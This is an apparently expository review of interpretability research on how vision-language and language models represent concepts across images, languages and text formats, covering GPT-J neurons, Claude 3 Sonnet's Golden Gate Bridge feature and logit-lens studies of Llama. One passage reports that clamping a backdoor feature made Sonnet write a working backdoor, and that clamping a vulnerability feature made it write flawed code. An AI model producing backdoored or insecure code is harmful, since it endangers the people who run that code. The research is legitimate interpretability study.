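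The defence helped newer chat models much less. Liu and colleagues applied it to the vision encoders of seven models from the Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5 and Gemma 3 families, then asked the models questions about images with misleading text. Accuracy rose by 0.01 to 1.73 points, although they call the gains substantial in their abstract. Hufe and colleagues had anticipated this kind of difficulty, since many chat models pass the lists of numbers for all the image patches to the language model. Information about the text can therefore still reach the language model when the heads that feed the class token are switched off.

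## Neurons that respond to images in a transformer trained only on text

CLIP learned by matching images with captions, so its multimodal neurons may be a product of that task. In *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers*, Schwettmann, Chowdhury and colleagues (2023) looked for similar neurons in GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter language model trained only on text. They compared the case to one William Molyneux raised with John Locke in 1688, when he asked whether a blind person who gained sight would recognise by eye the objects they already knew by touch. In 2011, vision researchers found that people whose sight was restored by surgery could not do so at first but learned to within days.

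### Joining two separately trained models

GPT-J has no way of taking in an image. Schwettmann and her colleagues used a method called LiMBeR, which Merullo, Castricato and colleagues (2022) describe in *Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space*. A separate image encoder cuts a photograph into 196 patches and turns patch *i* into a list of 1,024 numbers, **v**ᵢ. A linear layer then converts each list to the length that GPT-J uses for a token:

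$$\mathbf{x}_i = P\,\mathbf{v}_i$$

GPT-J receives the 196 converted lists, or image tokens, followed by the words "A picture of", and continues the text. Training on about three million captioned images adjusts only the weights in *P*, while the encoder and GPT-J stay frozen. A linear layer can do little more than rotate, stretch and mix its input, so Merullo and colleagues expected the method to work only if the two models already organised information in similar ways.

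The meaning of a successful result depends on the image encoder. CLIP's encoder learned from captions, so it may already group images the way words do. Schwettmann's study instead used BEIT, which learned by predicting hidden parts of photographs, without captions or category labels. The language model had been trained only on text, so captions could influence only the layer connecting it to BEIT.

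Merullo and colleagues had compared several encoders in this role. The caption score in the table, CIDEr-D, is higher when a caption uses informative words that also appear in human captions. The photographs used for this score come from COCO, a standard collection with human-written captions and object outlines. The last column gives the share of animal photographs whose caption named the right animal.

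| Image encoder | Language in its training | Caption score | Animals named |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Captions | 54.9 | 59% |
| NFRN50 | Category labels | 36.2 | 43% |
| BEIT | None | 22.3 | 13% |
| NFRN50 with random weights | None | 4.8 | 0.4% |

The linear layer learned from the same captions in every case, so the last row shows that it cannot supply a caption's content by itself. BEIT supplies some of that content, but much less than CLIP. Schwettmann and colleagues write that BEIT's captions are on par with CLIP's, but these scores do not support that claim. When GPT-J answered questions about images after four examples, it did worse with BEIT's image tokens (31.7%) than with no image (37.0%).

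When the caption named the wrong animal, it was usually a similar one, and BEIT's representations grouped animals more by traits such as living in water than by species. Further training BEIT on category labels raised the caption score from 22.3 to 51.0. This is close to the comparison missing from the work on CLIP, between the same network with and without language, and the result fits the idea that words shape a vision encoder's categories. However, the training used labels instead of captions, and the score measures the finished captions instead of neurons.

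### From a caption word to a neuron

The search for neurons starts from the caption that GPT-J writes for a photograph. Schwettmann and colleagues took the first noun, *c*, because later words depend more on what the model has already written. They then estimated how much each MLP neuron had contributed to it. For neuron *k* at image patch *p*, the attribution score is

$$g_{k,c} = Z^k_p \,\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial Z^k_p}$$

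Here *Z* is the neuron's value before the MLP's nonlinear function, and *yᶜ* is the score GPT-J gives the noun before converting scores to probabilities. The derivative measures how much the noun's score would change if *Z* changed slightly. Multiplying the derivative by *Z* gives a rough estimate of how far the score would fall without the neuron. One backward pass gives this estimate for all of GPT-J's neurons, 16,384 in each of its 28 layers.

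An MLP neuron adds a fixed direction to the residual stream, scaled by its activation. To find out what the high-scoring neurons add, the researchers passed each one's direction through GPT-J's output layer, which normally turns the model's final state into scores for possible next tokens, and listed the ten highest-scoring tokens. For one neuron in layer 14, the list included "horses", "racing", "ponies" and "ridden". For another neuron, it included "upstairs", "homeowners", "apartments" and "houses". Many of these neurons seem to correspond to a topic more than a single object, as the neurons in CLIP do.

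Some of the lists don't make sense. One neuron is among the 20 highest-scoring for five of the seven example photographs, and its tokens include "lihood" and "Advertisements". The team therefore called a neuron interpretable only if at least seven of its ten tokens were English words of three letters or more. About half of the high-scoring neurons met this standard. Their words matched the photographs nearly as well as GPT-J's captions did, scoring 23.4 against 23.6 on CLIPScore, which uses CLIP to measure how well a text matches an image. The random baseline scored 21.7, so the three scores are close.

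Finally, the researchers checked which parts of an image activate each neuron. A neuron has one activation per patch, which gives a 14-by-14 map of the photograph. They kept the most active 5% of the map and measured its overlap with the outline of the object. In all 12 categories they tested, the multimodal neurons matched the outlines better than random neurons from the same layers. They also picked neurons using training photographs from ten ImageNet categories and found that these neurons were most active on new photographs of their own category. This is evidence that the neurons are specific, but the test was easy because the team chose the ten categories to be diverse, so a neuron could be most active on horses without distinguishing them from zebras.

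The invariance test is also incomplete because Schwettmann and colleagues did not report whether the horse neuron fires when GPT-J reads the word "horse". They call a neuron multimodal when it responds to part of an image and promotes a related word in the model's output. *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports neurons that respond strongly to both image and text tokens, usually for the same concept, in models that handle both. Other neurons in those models respond only to image tokens or only to text.

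### Switching the neurons off

Schwettmann and colleagues tested whether the neurons causally affect the model's output by switching them off in order of their attribution scores and measuring the probability of the original noun. Switching off 6,400 neurons, about 1.4% of the total, lowered that probability by 80% on average. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen neurons in the same layers hardly changed it.

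GPT-J described one photograph as "a dog with a cat". Turning off the top 100 neurons changed the caption to "a lion and a zebra". With 200 off, the caption mentioned a dog and a cat again, but with 800 off it was "a tiger and a tiger", and with 3,200 off it was "a tiger". Turning off 6,400 random neurons did not change the original caption. GPT-J seems to have lost the information about which animals the photograph showed, but not the information that it showed animals.

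The result is good evidence that the model uses these neurons as a group, but weaker evidence about any one of them. A caption about a cake with a message on it did not change until 800 neurons were switched off, so GPT-J evidently spreads the information across many neurons. The random neurons are also a weak control, because the attribution score estimates how much a neuron supports the noun, and neurons with high scores should matter more. A stronger control would switch off the neurons that scored highest for a different photograph, to test whether the caption for a dog still includes "dog" when the neurons for "cake" are off.

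### Whether the linear layer does the translating

The linear layer learned from captions, so perhaps it turns an image patch of a dog into something close to GPT-J's usual input for the word "dog". GPT-J would then be processing words as it always does, and its neurons' responses to images would be unsurprising.

Schwettmann and her colleagues compared each image token from 1,000 photographs with the embeddings of GPT-J's vocabulary and listed the five nearest vocabulary tokens. For one patch of a photograph of a snowboarder, these were "nav", "GY", "+++", "done" and "Sets". Across all the photographs, the nearest tokens had an average CLIPScore of 19.17, compared with 19.22 for random lists of numbers and 27.89 for nouns from human captions. The researchers concluded that images are translated into language inside the transformer. They placed this translation fairly early because most of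 the high-scoring neurons were in layers 5 to 10.

*Cross-Modal Projection in Multimodal LLMs Doesn't Really Project Visual Attributes* (2024) offers some support. It reports that when the language model is frozen, the projection layer learns to use knowledge the language model already has, and does not itself extract the visual attributes that matter in a specialised field.

But the vocabulary test rules out only the translation of each patch into a word. By its middle layers, a language model has changed its representation of each word by adding information from the rest of the sentence. The linear layer could translate patches into that later form, and a comparison with input embeddings would miss it. Schwettmann and colleagues acknowledged that researchers know too little about how these spaces are organised.

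### Where later studies find word-like image tokens

The first follow-up studies mostly agreed that images become word-like inside the language model, though later than layers 5 to 10. *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (2024) applied the logit lens, which reads an intermediate activation as if it came from the final layer, to LLaVA 1.5. In the middle-to-late layers, the image tokens decoded to words for the object in the corresponding patch. In a second model, Qwen2-VL-2B, the best layer was on average the 25th of 29. However, the logit lens favours late layers because it compares every activation with the model's output.

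In *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs*, Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) avoided this bias by using sparse autoencoders that other researchers had trained on text at every layer of Gemma-2-2b, a small language model from Google. They connected a frozen CLIP encoder to the frozen language model with a linear layer. Then they measured how accurately each autoencoder reconstructed the image tokens, how few features it needed, and whether the labels of the most active features matched the image. All three measures leveled off around layer 18 of 26, and in the earlier layers the image tokens did not resemble the model's representations of text.

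Kravets, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders*, also found that image tokens resembled text only in the later layers of two Gemma models. In LLaMA-3.1-8B, they did not resemble text at any layer. The team then trained the linear layer with an added penalty for image tokens that the text dictionaries reconstruct badly. With this training, the image tokens resembled text from the first layer in all three models. A linear layer trained this way can therefore do much more of the translation than Schwettmann's results suggest.

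In *LatentLens*, Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) argue that even ordinary training gives interpretable image tokens at the input. They ran almost three million short descriptions through each language model and stored the representations of the words at eight layers. This let them compare an image token with words in context, such as "clocks" in "stone tower with gold clocks", from any of those layers. Across 15 models, GPT-5 judged at least one of the five nearest words to be related to the image for 68% of image tokens, compared with 32% for input embeddings and 24% for the logit lens.

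The criterion is lenient, because a word counts even if it is only loosely related to the patch or describes something elsewhere in the image. It still separates trained models from nearly untrained ones, since only about 12% of one model's image tokens met it after the first 100 training steps. The result also held for DINOv2, an encoder trained, like BEIT, without text.

At the input, the image tokens were usually closest to word representations from the language model's middle layers, often layer 8 or 16. The vocabulary test would miss this form of translation. Schwettmann's negative result may also depend on the choice of GPT-J. When Krojer and colleagues made a similar comparison with input embeddings, 34% to 62% of image tokens were interpretable in models built on OLMo, but fewer than 20% were in models built on Qwen2.

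These findings may explain why the text dictionaries matched so late in Gemma. Krojer and colleagues found that image tokens change little as they pass through the early layers, while text tokens change quickly. If image tokens start out in a middle-layer form, a dictionary trained on text will fit them only from the layers where text tokens have reached a similar form. Nobody has tested this explanation in Gemma, and it does not explain why LLaMA-3.1-8B had no match at all. The depth at which image tokens can be read as words also varies by object. In logit-lens examples from *Encoded but Unused* (2026), tokens for a plate give "plate" only from the middle layers on, whereas those for a hat and a bowl give the right word in the earliest layers.

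The later work therefore supports the finding that neurons inside a language model turn image information into words, but not the claim that they do all the translating. More likely, the linear layer puts image information into a form that the language model already uses for meaning, and neurons deeper in the model turn it into particular words.

Krojer and colleagues did not test whether the language model uses the resemblance. Kravets and colleagues did, by adding a text feature, such as the one for "dog", to the patches that showed a different object. With an ordinary linear layer between DINOv2 and Gemma-2-2b, this replaced the object in the model's description for 3 of 100 photographs. With the extra penalty in training, it did so for 87.

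Captions also matter more in this setting than the choice of BEIT might suggest. Krojer and colleagues trained one connecting layer on a different task, saying only whether an object was at the top or bottom of the image. The share of interpretable image tokens fell by 34 percentage points, and the remaining interpretable tokens gave generic words such as "upper" and "background". Replacing the usual three-layer connection with a linear one made almost no difference. The two models may organise information similarly before they are connected, but the connecting layer seems to need captions, or something like them, to match what an image shows to words.

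## The Golden Gate Bridge feature and others like it in Claude 3 Sonnet

Claude 3 Sonnet accepts images as well as text, so it did not need the image encoder that researchers had to attach to GPT-J. Templeton and colleagues published their study of its features in May 2024, less than three months after Anthropic released the model, and posted a preprint version in May 2026. Their best-known example is a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. It responds to the bridge in several languages and in photographs, although the sparse autoencoder used to find it was trained only on text.

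The team trained three sparse autoencoders on the residual stream halfway through the model, where they expected to find abstract features. Working with the residual stream also took less compute than working with an MLP layer. Because the stream sums the outputs of all earlier layers, it can combine parts of a feature that the model computes in different layers. The autoencoders' training data resembled Sonnet's but included no images and no conversations between a user and an assistant.

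| Features in the dictionary | Dead features | Features left (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 12 million |

A feature is dead if it did not fire on a sample of ten million tokens. In all three dictionaries, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations at this layer. The features may therefore miss up to 35% of that variance. The team had no direct way to measure how good a dictionary was, so they relied on the training loss.

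Researchers could find concepts in CLIP by looking at single neurons, but this rarely works in Sonnet. Templeton and colleagues took a random subset of features from the smallest dictionary and compared each with every neuron in the earlier layers. For 82% of them, the best match had a correlation of 0.3 or less, and the best-matching neurons they inspected were almost unrelated to the features in meaning. In *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Robert Huben, co-author of an earlier paper on sparse autoencoders, objected that 0.3 is a high correlation. When he simulated random activations, the best match stayed below 0.02. He is right that features and neurons must be related, but they can still represent different concepts. For example, a neuron that fires for American landmarks in general would correlate with the bridge feature.

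### Six languages and a photograph

Almost all the text that activates the bridge feature most strongly refers to the bridge. To test the feature in other languages, Templeton and colleagues used the first sentence of the Wikipedia article about the bridge in Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Russian, Vietnamese and Greek, after deleting any English in brackets. In all six, the bridge feature had a higher average activation than any other feature, even though only Vietnamese uses the Latin alphabet. By contrast, Goh and colleagues found no neuron in CLIP that responded to the meaning of a word in a non-Latin script.

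The researchers described this as a basic check. One sentence per language is too few to measure how often the feature fails to activate on mentions of the bridge. Most of the sentences also mention San Francisco or California, so sentences about other things in the city would have been a useful control.

Images are a harder test, because the autoencoder had never processed any. When the team showed Sonnet a picture of the bridge, some of the strongest features also fired for many unrelated images. To remove these, the team discarded every feature that was also active on a picture of the singer Taylor Swift. The bridge feature was the strongest that remained. The next strongest were two features for San Francisco, which fire for descriptions of its sights and for its phone numbers, and one for landmarks and nature trails.

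The autoencoder was trained without image activations, so it could not have merged separate text and image directions into one feature to save space. Sonnet itself must therefore represent a picture of the bridge partly along the direction it uses for the bridge in text. This is stronger evidence for a shared representation than the multilingual check. However, the ranking leaves out features that the researchers discarded, and they chose their example images by hand, mostly from Wikimedia Commons.

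Four features besides the Golden Gate Bridge feature were strongly active on the word "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge". One responds to the word "bridge" in several languages, another to phrases containing "Golden Gate", a third to the word for "bridge" in the names of particular bridges (such as the German *Königin-Luise-Brücke*), and a fourth to famous landmarks such as Machu Picchu. Sonnet seems to represent the name, the kind of structure and the individual bridge at the same time, using separate features.

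The features nearest in direction to the Golden Gate Bridge feature are for other places in San Francisco, such as Alcatraz. Features for Lake Tahoe and Yosemite are further away, and those for tourist regions in other countries are further still. In a summary for general readers, Anthropic also lists the Golden State Warriors basketball team, the 1906 earthquake and Alfred Hitchcock's film *Vertigo* as neighbours, and concludes that the model's organisation of concepts matches human ideas of similarity "at least somewhat". Neither the paper nor the summary compares these distances with similarity ratings from people. The neighbours share a topic more than a category, since they include a basketball team and a film as well as places. Sonnet resembles CLIP in this respect, although its neighbours do not seem to include words that are only spelled alike, such as "Francis" and "France".

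### Turning the feature up

To test causal use, Templeton and colleagues clamped features, which means holding them at a chosen level while the model runs. They split the model's activations **x** into the autoencoder's reconstruction and the part it fails to capture, changed one feature in the reconstruction, and added the uncaptured part back unchanged. In the notation used earlier for sparse autoencoders, setting feature *i* to the value *v* gives

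$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + \big(v - f_i(\mathbf{x})\big)\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

They did this at every token. When they set the bridge feature to ten times its highest observed activation, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. Sonnet normally says it has no physical form when asked about it, but Anthropic reports that the altered model replied, "I am the Golden Gate Bridge". It also brought up the bridge in answer to almost any other question. Anthropic let the public talk to this version for 24 hours as a demonstration, which it called *Golden Gate Claude* (2024). In *The Eiffel Tower Llama*, Louapre (2025) describes trying to do the same with a small open model and the Eiffel Tower, which was harder than he thought readers would expect.

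The researchers had named the feature based on the text that activates it, and turning it up in unrelated conversations had the effect they would expect from that name. This is good evidence that the feature's direction carries information about the bridge to later layers. It doesn't show that the model relies on the feature at its usual strength, because the researchers set it to ten times its maximum, far outside the normal range. They usually had to go beyond that range to get interesting results, perhaps because a feature normally fires together with related ones and they were changing only one. At extreme settings, such as a hundred times the maximum, the model typically produces nonsense.

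Switching features off is a better test of whether the model relies on them. The team gave Sonnet the prompt "Fact: The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is", which the model correctly completes with "Sacramento". They set each active feature to zero, one position at a time, and measured how much this reduced the model's preference for "Sacramento" over "Albany", the next most likely capital. The five features with the largest effects were for Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers, Bryant's team. A person might use the same concepts to work out the answer.

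The team also estimated these effects without switching off any features. They used the kind of attribution score that Schwettmann and colleagues used for neurons in GPT-J, but applied it to the difference between the model's scores for "Sacramento" and "Albany". Across this prompt and one about a person's feelings, the estimates correlated with the measured effects at about 0.8.

When Templeton and colleagues changed the question to ask for the biggest rival of Bryant's team, the features for Bryant and the Lakers still had the largest effects, but those for California and Los Angeles had little effect. The model therefore seems to use the California feature when the question requires it, not whenever Bryant is mentioned. They admit that the example is "somewhat cherry-picked". On some other prompts, the most important features mainly reflected the words in the prompt or the word the model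 was about to produce. They did not report a similar test for the bridge feature.

### The weak activations

To test how specific the bridge feature is, the team had Claude 3 Opus rate roughly 1,000 of the feature's activations on a scale from 0 to 3. The strongest activations got high ratings. Ratings fell as activations weakened, and the weaker activations were on text about similar bridges, other San Francisco landmarks and monuments.

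Huben argued that the feature's name describes only a small part of its activity. He estimated by eye from the team's graph that the text is about the bridge in less than 10% of cases where the feature is active. By Claude 3 Opus's ratings, the text in the median case is irrelevant to the bridge. He compared the name to calling water "the drowning liquid". He thought the team's presentation hid the problem because they sampled text at evenly spaced levels of activation without saying how common each level was.

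He also explained why this matters to an operator who shuts a model down whenever its "code error" feature fires. If most weak activations have nothing to do with errors, the operator will get many false alarms, and raising the threshold to avoid them will let some real errors through.

Templeton and colleagues had partly anticipated the objection. They wrote that they did not expect very weak activations to mean much, and that setting them to zero can make a feature more specific without making the reconstruction much worse. They added that the largest activations have the most effect on the model's behaviour. They also suggested several reasons why weak activations might not fit the label: the activations could reflect low confidence, the autoencoder could be separating features badly, other features could be interfering, or the label could be slightly wrong.

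A commenter on Huben's post agreed that researchers should not name features after their strongest examples but proposed weighting each activation by its strength. This could change the result considerably. For example, if a hypothetical feature fired 8 times at strength 50 for the bridge and 92 times at strength 1 for other things, the bridge would account for only 8% of the activations but 81% of their total strength. Nobody in the discussion calculated the weighted figure for the real feature.

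The same commenter warned that weak activations may still take part in other computations, and that several weakly active features might together represent something, such as deception, that none of their names would suggest. Huben replied that researchers could ignore everything below about half of a feature's maximum activation, but he wanted to know how many tokens have any feature above that level. If few do, the features with reliable names describe little of what the model is doing.

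The Kobe Bryant experiment gives some support to this worry, because features that were not among the most active still affected the answer. The Lakers feature was the 70th most active on the prompt and the California feature the 97th, yet both were among the five that affected the answer most. Across features, the correlation between activation and the effect of switching the feature off was only 0.12. This doesn't contradict the team's reply, which concerns strong and weak activations of the same feature rather than differences between features.

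Huben's objection weakens the claim that the feature is specific to the bridge, but not the evidence for invariance, since the feature does fire strongly for the bridge in many forms. CLIP's East Africa neuron, which activates at medium strength for people's ethnicity, shows why researchers cannot dismiss weaker activations as noise. The team could settle much of the question by publishing how often each level of activation occurs. Huben also suggested searching a large body of text for the exact phrase "Golden Gate Bridge" and plotting how strongly the feature responds each time, which would reveal any mentions it misses.

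### Faulty code and discussion of faulty code

To find out whether Sonnet has features for subjects more abstract than a named object like the bridge, Templeton and colleagues turned to computer programs, where it is usually clear whether something is right or wrong. One feature in the smallest dictionary fired when a variable called "right" was misspelled "rihgt" in Python. It fired for the same mistake in C and Scheme, but not when "turn rihgt" appeared in English directions, so it does not simply detect typing errors. It also fired when code divided by zero, wrote past the end of an array or asserted that 1 equals 2.

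The team then clamped this feature while the model predicted the output of short programs. With the feature at three times its maximum, Sonnet predicted an error message for a correct program. With the feature at minus five times its maximum, it predicted that the misspelled program would run and print the right answer. After a small change to the prompt, it rewrote the program without the mistake, although this depended on the exact wording. A feature that responded only to odd-looking text would probably not have these effects.

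Programmers already have words for what the error feature represents, such as "bug" and "error", so it is also a good candidate for matching a human concept. The researchers suspected that the model has many other features for particular kinds of error, and they did not claim that this one covers every kind. It was the only concrete example they had found of a code feature that spans many programming languages. Several features for Python syntax worked to some extent in the related language Java but not in more distant ones such as Haskell.

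A second code feature responds to security vulnerabilities, in code and in general discussion. It also fires for images of people getting past security measures. When the team clamped it to five times its maximum, Sonnet wrote a program that reserved one byte too few for a piece of text, a classic security flaw, and never released the memory. The same dictionary has a separate, narrower feature for the word "vulnerability" in discussions of security.

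A third feature fires for discussions of backdoors, hidden ways into a computer system. It also fires for images of hidden cameras, concealed audio recorders and jewellery with a USB drive inside. Clamping it to a high value made Sonnet write a working backdoor with a variable named "socket_backdoor". Few people would call a hidden camera a backdoor. "Secret access to other people's information" fits the images better, and a researcher who had seen only text might not have thought of it. The invariance between text and images is impressive, but it is uncertain which human concept the feature matches.

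The best-controlled example is a feature for addition. It fires on the name of a function, such as "bar", if the program defines that function to add two numbers, but not if the function multiplies them. The name is arbitrary and the same in both versions, so the feature must depend on what the function does. It also fires if "bar" only calls another function that adds. When the team clamped the feature while Sonnet was evaluating a function that multiplied 1 by 2, Sonnet answered 3 and explained that the function returns a sum.

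### Concepts too rare for the dictionary

Examples like these cannot show how many of a model's concepts a dictionary contains. Sonnet can name every London borough, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them in their largest dictionary. To study the gaps, they tested 100 to 200 chemical elements and similar numbers of cities, animals and foods. They gave the model each name in a short phrase, had Sonnet describe the five most active features, and asked a person to judge whether any description identified that concept.

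A dictionary was more likely to contain a concept if its name was common in the training text. In all three dictionaries, the frequency at which a concept had an even chance of having its own feature was slightly below

$$p_{50} \approx \frac{1}{N_{\text{alive}}}$$

where *N* counts the features that are not dead. The largest dictionary has about 12 million of these, so a concept needs to appear roughly once in 12 million tokens. For a concept that appears once in a billion tokens, researchers should expect to need about a billion live features. The team thought its dictionaries were probably orders of magnitude too small, and finding every feature with these methods would take more computing power than training Sonnet did.

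This relationship may depend on the text used to train the autoencoder rather than the text used to train Sonnet. The two were too similar for the researchers to separate their effects. A commenter on Huben's post had trained an autoencoder only on chess data and found only chess features, but the model had also received extra training on chess, so that result doesn't separate the effects either. The frequencies are also approximate, because a search for "lead" finds the verb as well as the metal.

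The model may represent a concept that has no feature of its own. In the team's example, features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together be enough to identify New York City. One concept can also have several features. The smallest dictionary has one feature for San Francisco, the next has two, and the largest has eleven more specific ones. The Golden Gate Bridge may have its own feature partly because it is famous and the dictionary is large.

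Neither Anthropic's summary nor the full study gives the number of features that are multimodal and multilingual. The summary describes features for entities such as cities and people this way, while the full study applies the description only to "many" features. The team compared 100 random features with 100 random neurons and found the features easier to interpret, but reported no similar sample for languages or images. Such a study would take features at random, test them on translations and matching pictures, and include unrelated material as a control. Without one, the bridge feature shows that a feature can be independent of language and modality, but not that this is typical of Sonnet.

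### Eyes in characters, code and prose

In an October 2025 note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, Julius Tarng, Purvi Goel and Isaac Kauvar looked at pictures made entirely of text. ASCII art arranges ordinary characters into an image, such as two @ signs for eyes. SVG is a code that describes a drawing as a list of shapes, each with a position, size and colour. Both reach the model as text, so this is a test across text formats, not across text and images. But an @ sign, a line of code for a circle and the word "eye" have little in common as strings of characters.

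The team had Claude draw smiley faces in ASCII and SVG, removed any comments that said what they showed, and used a sparse autoencoder on a middle layer of Claude 3.5 Haiku to examine its features. One feature fired on the eyes in both the ASCII face and the SVG code, and on descriptions of eyes in several languages. An @ sign by itself did not activate it. In the ASCII face, the feature fired only if the lines forming the top of the head were present, and in the SVG face only if an earlier circle formed the outline.

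When the researchers moved the eyes above these lines, the feature stopped firing, even though the rest of the face was still there. This kind of language model processes text in order, so when it reaches an @ sign it has no information about what comes next. Similarly, in the SVG code for a dog drawn by a person, the nose came before the eyes and activated no nose feature until the researchers moved it after them. The feature therefore depends on the order of the shapes in the code, even though that order doesn't affect how the drawing looks unless the shapes overlap.

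The features also sometimes responded to the wrong parts. In the base version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the eye feature partly activated on the ears and nose of an SVG dog. After the team moved the mouth and tail away from the eyes, the mouth feature responded most to the dog's red collar. The researchers compared such mistakes to people seeing animals in clouds or faces in their cereal, but could not tell whether the mouth feature responded to the collar because of its shape or its place in the code. They are also inconsistent about how much surface details matter, describing the Haiku feature as sensitive to the colour of circles in one passage and resilient to changes of colour in another.

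The researchers identified features in Sonnet 4.5 by looking at ordinary sentences about smiles, eyes or cats. To test whether these features also affect drawings, they gave the model the code for a smiley face, asked for a simple drawing in a similar style, and turned features up or down. Turning down a "say smile" feature, which makes the word "smile" more likely, produced a frown, and turning it down about half as much produced a straight mouth. Turning up a "say cat" feature added ears, whiskers and a muzzle. A feature found in prose can therefore change a drawing in a way that fits its label.

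Features that promote a word worked better for this than features that respond to it. The best evidence for invariance and the best evidence for causal use therefore come partly from different features, although the "say smile" feature also fired in the ASCII face, just before the mouth. The note does not report success rates, how many features work across formats, or whether the eye feature fires for a photograph of an eye. Anthropic asks readers to treat results in these updates like a colleague's preliminary experiments shared at a lab meeting, and the authors had not yet investigated how the characters and code activate the features.

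## Whether the shared space in Llama and similar models is English

In Claude 3 Sonnet, a Greek sentence about the Golden Gate Bridge activates the same feature as an English one. The feature might represent the bridge independently of any language, or it might represent the English name, with the model in effect translating the Greek first. The feature would pass the invariance test either way, but the shared representation would be neutral between languages only in the former case. Most research on this question uses models with public weights, such as Meta's Llama series, because anyone can inspect and change their activations.

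### Reading a middle layer as words

A language model has an output list of numbers for every token in its vocabulary. It makes a prediction by comparing its final activations with each of these lists. The residual stream has the same length at every layer, so the logit lens, which researchers used to decode LLaVA's image tokens, can make the same comparison earlier. A blogger who writes as nostalgebraist introduced the method in a 2020 post called *interpreting GPT*. Let **h**ⱼ be the residual stream after layer *j*, scaled as the model scales its final activations, and let **u**ₜ be the output list for token *t*. The lens gives the token the probability

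$$P_j(t) = \frac{\exp(\mathbf{u}_t \cdot \mathbf{h}_j)}{\sum_{t'} \exp(\mathbf{u}_{t'} \cdot \mathbf{h}_j)}$$

At the last layer, this is the model's actual prediction. In GPT-2, the earliest layers sometimes gave nonsense, and later ones gave sensible guesses that gradually approached the final answer.

Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, used the lens on Llama-2. English makes up 89.7% of this model's training text and Chinese only 0.13%, which is still about 2.6 billion tokens. The researchers wrote prompts with one obvious next word. The translation prompt gives four French words with their Chinese translations, then a fifth French word, such as *fleur* ("flower"), for the model to translate. In the repetition task, the model copies a Chinese word. In the fill-in task, it supplies the missing word in a Chinese sentence, such as "ball" in a description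 of what people use to play football.

The team chose 139 Chinese words that are single tokens and have single-token English translations, so they could read both probabilities directly from the lens. They also tested German, French and Russian, leaving out words that start with the same token as their English translation.

In the translation and fill-in tasks, neither the Chinese word nor the English one had a noticeable probability in the first half of the layers. Around the middle, the English word's probability rose sharply and then declined. The Chinese word's probability overtook it and spiked in the last five layers. When Llama-2 translates *fleur* into Chinese, for example, the lens shows "flower" in the middle layers, although the task doesn't involve English. The pattern was the same in models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters.

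In the repetition task, the probability of the Chinese word rose alongside that of the English word, whereas in the other languages the English word still came first. Wendler and colleagues suspected that the difference came from how Llama-2 splits words into tokens. All of the Chinese test words were single tokens, compared with 55% of the French, 43% of the German and 13% of the Russian words. The model seems to pass through English less when it has a token for the whole word.

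### How a neutral concept can decode to an English word

These results do not show that Llama-2 translates its input into English, because the logit lens can only map representations to tokens in the output vocabulary. No token stands for a flower independently of language, so even a language-neutral representation of a flower would appear as a word in some language.

For example, suppose the model's state has length 10 and points entirely along a neutral "flower" direction. If the output list for the English word has a component of 0.9 along this direction and the list for the Chinese word has a component of 0.5, their scores are 9 and 5. The lens then makes the English word *e*⁴, or about 55, times as likely as the Chinese one, even though the state contains nothing specific to English. The English word only needs a larger component along the "flower" direction, which could easily happen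 in a model that has processed far more English.

The lens also misses any part of a state that does not resemble a token. To estimate how much this is, Wendler and colleagues defined a quantity called token energy:

$$E(\mathbf{h})^2 = \frac{\text{average over } t \text{ of } \cos^2(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{u}_t)}{\text{average over } t, t' \text{ of } \cos^2(\mathbf{u}_t, \mathbf{u}_{t'})}$$

The numerator measures how closely the state aligns with the vocabulary, and the denominator measures how closely the tokens align with one another. A state with low token energy contains mostly information that does not directly affect the next word. The table shows results for the largest Llama-2 model translating into Chinese. Entropy measures how widely the lens spreads its probability, and 15 bits would mean that all 32,000 tokens were equally likely.

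| Layers | Entropy | Token energy | Leading language |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–40 | About 14 bits | About 20% | None |
| 41–70 | 1–2 bits | About 20% | English |
| 71–80 | Low | Rises to 30% | Chinese |

Wendler and colleagues interpreted the middle stage as a "concept space" that lies closer to English than to other languages. On this view, Llama-2 works with concepts that have an English bias and turns them into Chinese words only at the end. The low token energy fits this view, since a state that merely held the English word should resemble the vocabulary more closely. But low token energy doesn't show that the rest of the state is neutral between languages, and the researchers acknowledged that they understood little about how the space is organised.

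Later papers often leave out this distinction. *LinguaMap* (2026) cites the study as confirming that Llama-2 reasons in an English-based space, and interprets Lindsey and colleagues' work on English as a default the same way.

### Chinese-dominant models, sums, code, pictures and sounds

If the middle layers favour English because of the training data, a model trained mostly on Chinese should favour Chinese. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, which argues more broadly that language models process different kinds of input in one shared space. The name comes from a theory that the anterior temporal lobe, a region of the human brain, combines information from sight, hearing and the other senses.

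Their main test does not use the vocabulary. Similarities between long lists of numbers are hard to interpret by themselves, so the researchers compared two of them. If *x* is a Chinese sentence, *y* its English translation and *z* an unrelated English sentence, the test asks whether

$$\cos\big(\mathbf{h}(x), \mathbf{h}(y)\big) > \cos\big(\mathbf{h}(x), \mathbf{h}(z)\big)$$

One study used 5,260 professionally translated pairs of English and Chinese sentences. The models tended to switch back to their dominant language after a full sentence, so the researchers added "This represents", or the Chinese equivalent, after each one and took the model's state at the last token. These states were more alike for translations than for unrelated sentences, especially in the middle layers. This held for Llama-2 and Llama-3, for Baichuan-2, which was trained mostly on Chinese, and for BLOOM, whose training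 languages are fairly balanced.

This is good evidence that the models represent the two languages similarly, and the method does not favour English. But the test is easy to pass, because an English sentence merely on the same topic might also have been a closer match than an unrelated one. The test also cannot show whether the shared representation is neutral between languages.

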